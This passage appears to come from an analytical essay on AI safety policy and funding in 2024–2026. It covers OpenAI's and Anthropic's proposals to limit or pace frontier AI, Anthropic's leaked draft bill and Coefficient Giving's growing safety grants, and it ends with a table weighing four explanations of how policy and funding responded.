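In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew, and that laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was too far beyond human understanding. OpenAI had carried on after the 2023 pause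 letter asked it for a similar limit, set at GPT-4.

Their stated reasons were technical and moral, but the proposal followed a summer of incidents, an employees' letter, an election and the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Any of these would have given OpenAI a reason to offer its own version of the rules. A limit that binds every laboratory is also much less of a disadvantage to OpenAI than one it adopts alone. Brockman's record is another reason for caution, because in August 2025 he was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted stricter AI laws.

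The same day, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still thought a pause was neither possible nor desirable, but he wanted companies to slow down because AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the essay is, though 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei proposed requiring by law.

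Anthropic's private lobbying had been less bold. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to block. What Anthropic knew about its models had not changed that much in the six weeks between the October draft and the November essay, so that knowledge alone cannot explain both. Criticism of the leaked draft may have influenced the essay.

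### Where the new money came from

Safety funding grew faster than policy in 2026. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

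The head of this work gave two main reasons. Her timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of the tools. She also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be large enough to use their money well. She did not cite public attention to AI. Most of the growth in 2025 also came before the 2026 incidents. However, one of the newer grants gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack.

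This is the best case after 2023 for the view that evidence influences research funding. It cannot show that policy funding responds mainly to attention, because the totals do not cover policy grants. The money expected from new donors was also a separate cause, much as rising asset prices were in 2021. And the funder could approve large grants quickly only because it had spent the previous year and a half hiring staff and simplifying its procedures.

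The table compares each case with the predictions of the four views. The verdicts are judgements, and "unclear" means that the view led to no firm prediction or that the evidence is not enough to test it.

| Case | Attention view | Evidence view | Different-jobs view | Preparation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy appetite, 2024 | Against. Awareness rose while policy stalled | Against, for governments. Models improved while policy stalled | Fits, if opposition made policy work less productive | Partly fits. Opponents had organised too |
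| SB 1047, 2024 | Unclear. The public was interested, but the bill failed | Unclear. The governor asked for better evidence under heavy lobbying | Fits. Opposition reduced what advocates could win | Fits. Prepared groups passed a bill, and industry stopped it |
| Open Philanthropy's research grants, 2025 | Against. No burst of publicity came first | Fits, after a delay of years | Fits. Better models made research more useful | Partly fits. Hiring limited the pace |
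| 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI, 2025 | Against. It cited timelines | Fits | Unclear. The change covered both research and policy careers | Unclear |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | Fits, for governments. Little attention and little policy | Partly fits. Specialists moved, but did not cite these models | Fits | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Against. Huge attention did not help safety policy | Fits. Specialists learned little about what AI could do | Partly fits. Attention moved governments, but towards rivalry | Against. Prepared groups could not redirect the attention |
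| GPT-5 and SB 53, 2025 | Against. A disappointing launch did not stop the law | Unclear. Progress was on trend | Unclear | Fits. Experts had prepared a narrower approach |
| Federal bills, 2026 | Partly fits. Concern was high, but it had been before | Partly fits. Sponsors cited progress, and incidents more often | Partly fits. Incidents supplied both evidence and attention | Fits. Drafts and coalitions were ready |
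| Company proposals, 2026 | Unclear. Political pressure was growing | Fits the stated reasons, which are interested | Unclear | Partly fits. Companies tried to shape the rules |
| Coefficient Giving's spending, 2026 | Against. Public attention was not a stated reason | Fits | Fits for research. Policy grants are not in the totals | Partly fits. Expected donors and new staff mattered |
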